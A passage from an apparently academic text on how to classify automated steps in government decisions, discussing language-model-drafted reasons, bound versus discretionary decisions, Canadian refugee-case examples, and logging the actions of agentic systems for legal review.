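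A rule-based program's reasons come from its comparison of Marko's income with the limit. A language model may produce the same reasons, but its output may also contain a wrong limit, worded just as confidently. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the explanations such models generate do not necessarily reflect the real basis of their output, and that fluent text can persuade people anyway. Only their classification, out of the four, has a class that captures this problem.

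How serious the problem is depends on the kind of decision. Marko's decision is bound, so the official can check the income and the limit. If both are right, the law requires the refusal, whatever happened inside the model. When a town awards a discretionary grant, however, the model could write a good explanation of why Pavel's family deserves the money more than Olga's. A court would read it as the town's weighing of the families' interests, although perhaps nobody had weighed them. The official would have to compare the two cases herself, preferably before she reads the draft.

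Governments already use language models, but in the best-documented examples the models give people information rather than decide their cases. Bad advice from a chatbot can still cost someone money. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how the MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. They also report that Estonia is adding a language model to Bürokratt so that it can answer complicated questions with data from public databases.

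Two recent Canadian examples show that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a model wrote the reasons for a decision. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports on a Federal Court ruling that a nonexistent citation undermined a decision against a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. Language models are known for inventing citations, but people also get references wrong, so the error does not prove that the adjudicator used a model. A lawyer quoted by Daily Hive describes refusal reasons that bore the same time stamp as the processing of the application. This raises doubts about human review, but an ordinary template could have produced the text just as quickly. IRCC replied that artificial intelligence makes no final decisions.

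An authority can prevent such doubts by keeping the model's draft and a record of what the official changed. It can also give the model a smaller task. A rule-based program could decide whether Marko qualifies and select the reasons, and the language model would only put those reasons into plain language. An official or a second program would then check the figures in the letter against those in the file. This procedure combines a hand-coded step with a general-purpose one. A mistake by the language model cannot change whether Marko gets the money, though it could still mislead him about why.

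### When to classify steps

The three levels are most useful for a first overview of an authority's systems. Røhl cites the Swedish National Audit Office's estimate that 13 agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 112 types of procedure in 2019, 121 million of them without human involvement. Nobody can study every step of that many procedures at once, but people can quickly find the ones that need attention first by asking whether a person takes part and whether the software learned from data. It is better to record the two answers separately, as in the two-way table, than to combine them into one level.

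A single label for the whole decision is enough when every case takes the same route and the software works the same way throughout, as in the automatic renewal of a parking permit. Designers should classify the steps separately when only some cases go to an official, or when a procedure combines written rules with a learned model. Otherwise they may put the safeguard in the wrong place, for example by training the officer who signs the letter when the errors come from the step that sorts the cases.

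Lawyers should do the same whenever an early step can end a case or largely determine its result. Ferrari Zumbini notes an ongoing debate over whether an automatic rejection is a final decision, which the person can challenge immediately, or only a preparatory act that an official later adopts. Labelling the whole procedure "hybrid" does not settle which it is, so the applicant may miss a deadline.

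Some legal questions still concern the procedure as a whole, such as whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR. The list of steps provides the evidence for answering them. Without it, either side could give an accurate but partial account. For example, an authority could cite only the signature at the end, while an applicant could cite only the algorithm at the beginning.

Agentic systems will make such lists harder to draw up. An agent handling a benefit claim might decide to query a register, write to an employer and then ask the applicant for a lease, and it might take different steps in the next case. Because the designers do not know these steps in advance, they cannot classify them, but they can limit which actions the agent may take without an official and have the system log every action so that a lawyer can reconstruct the steps of a particular case.
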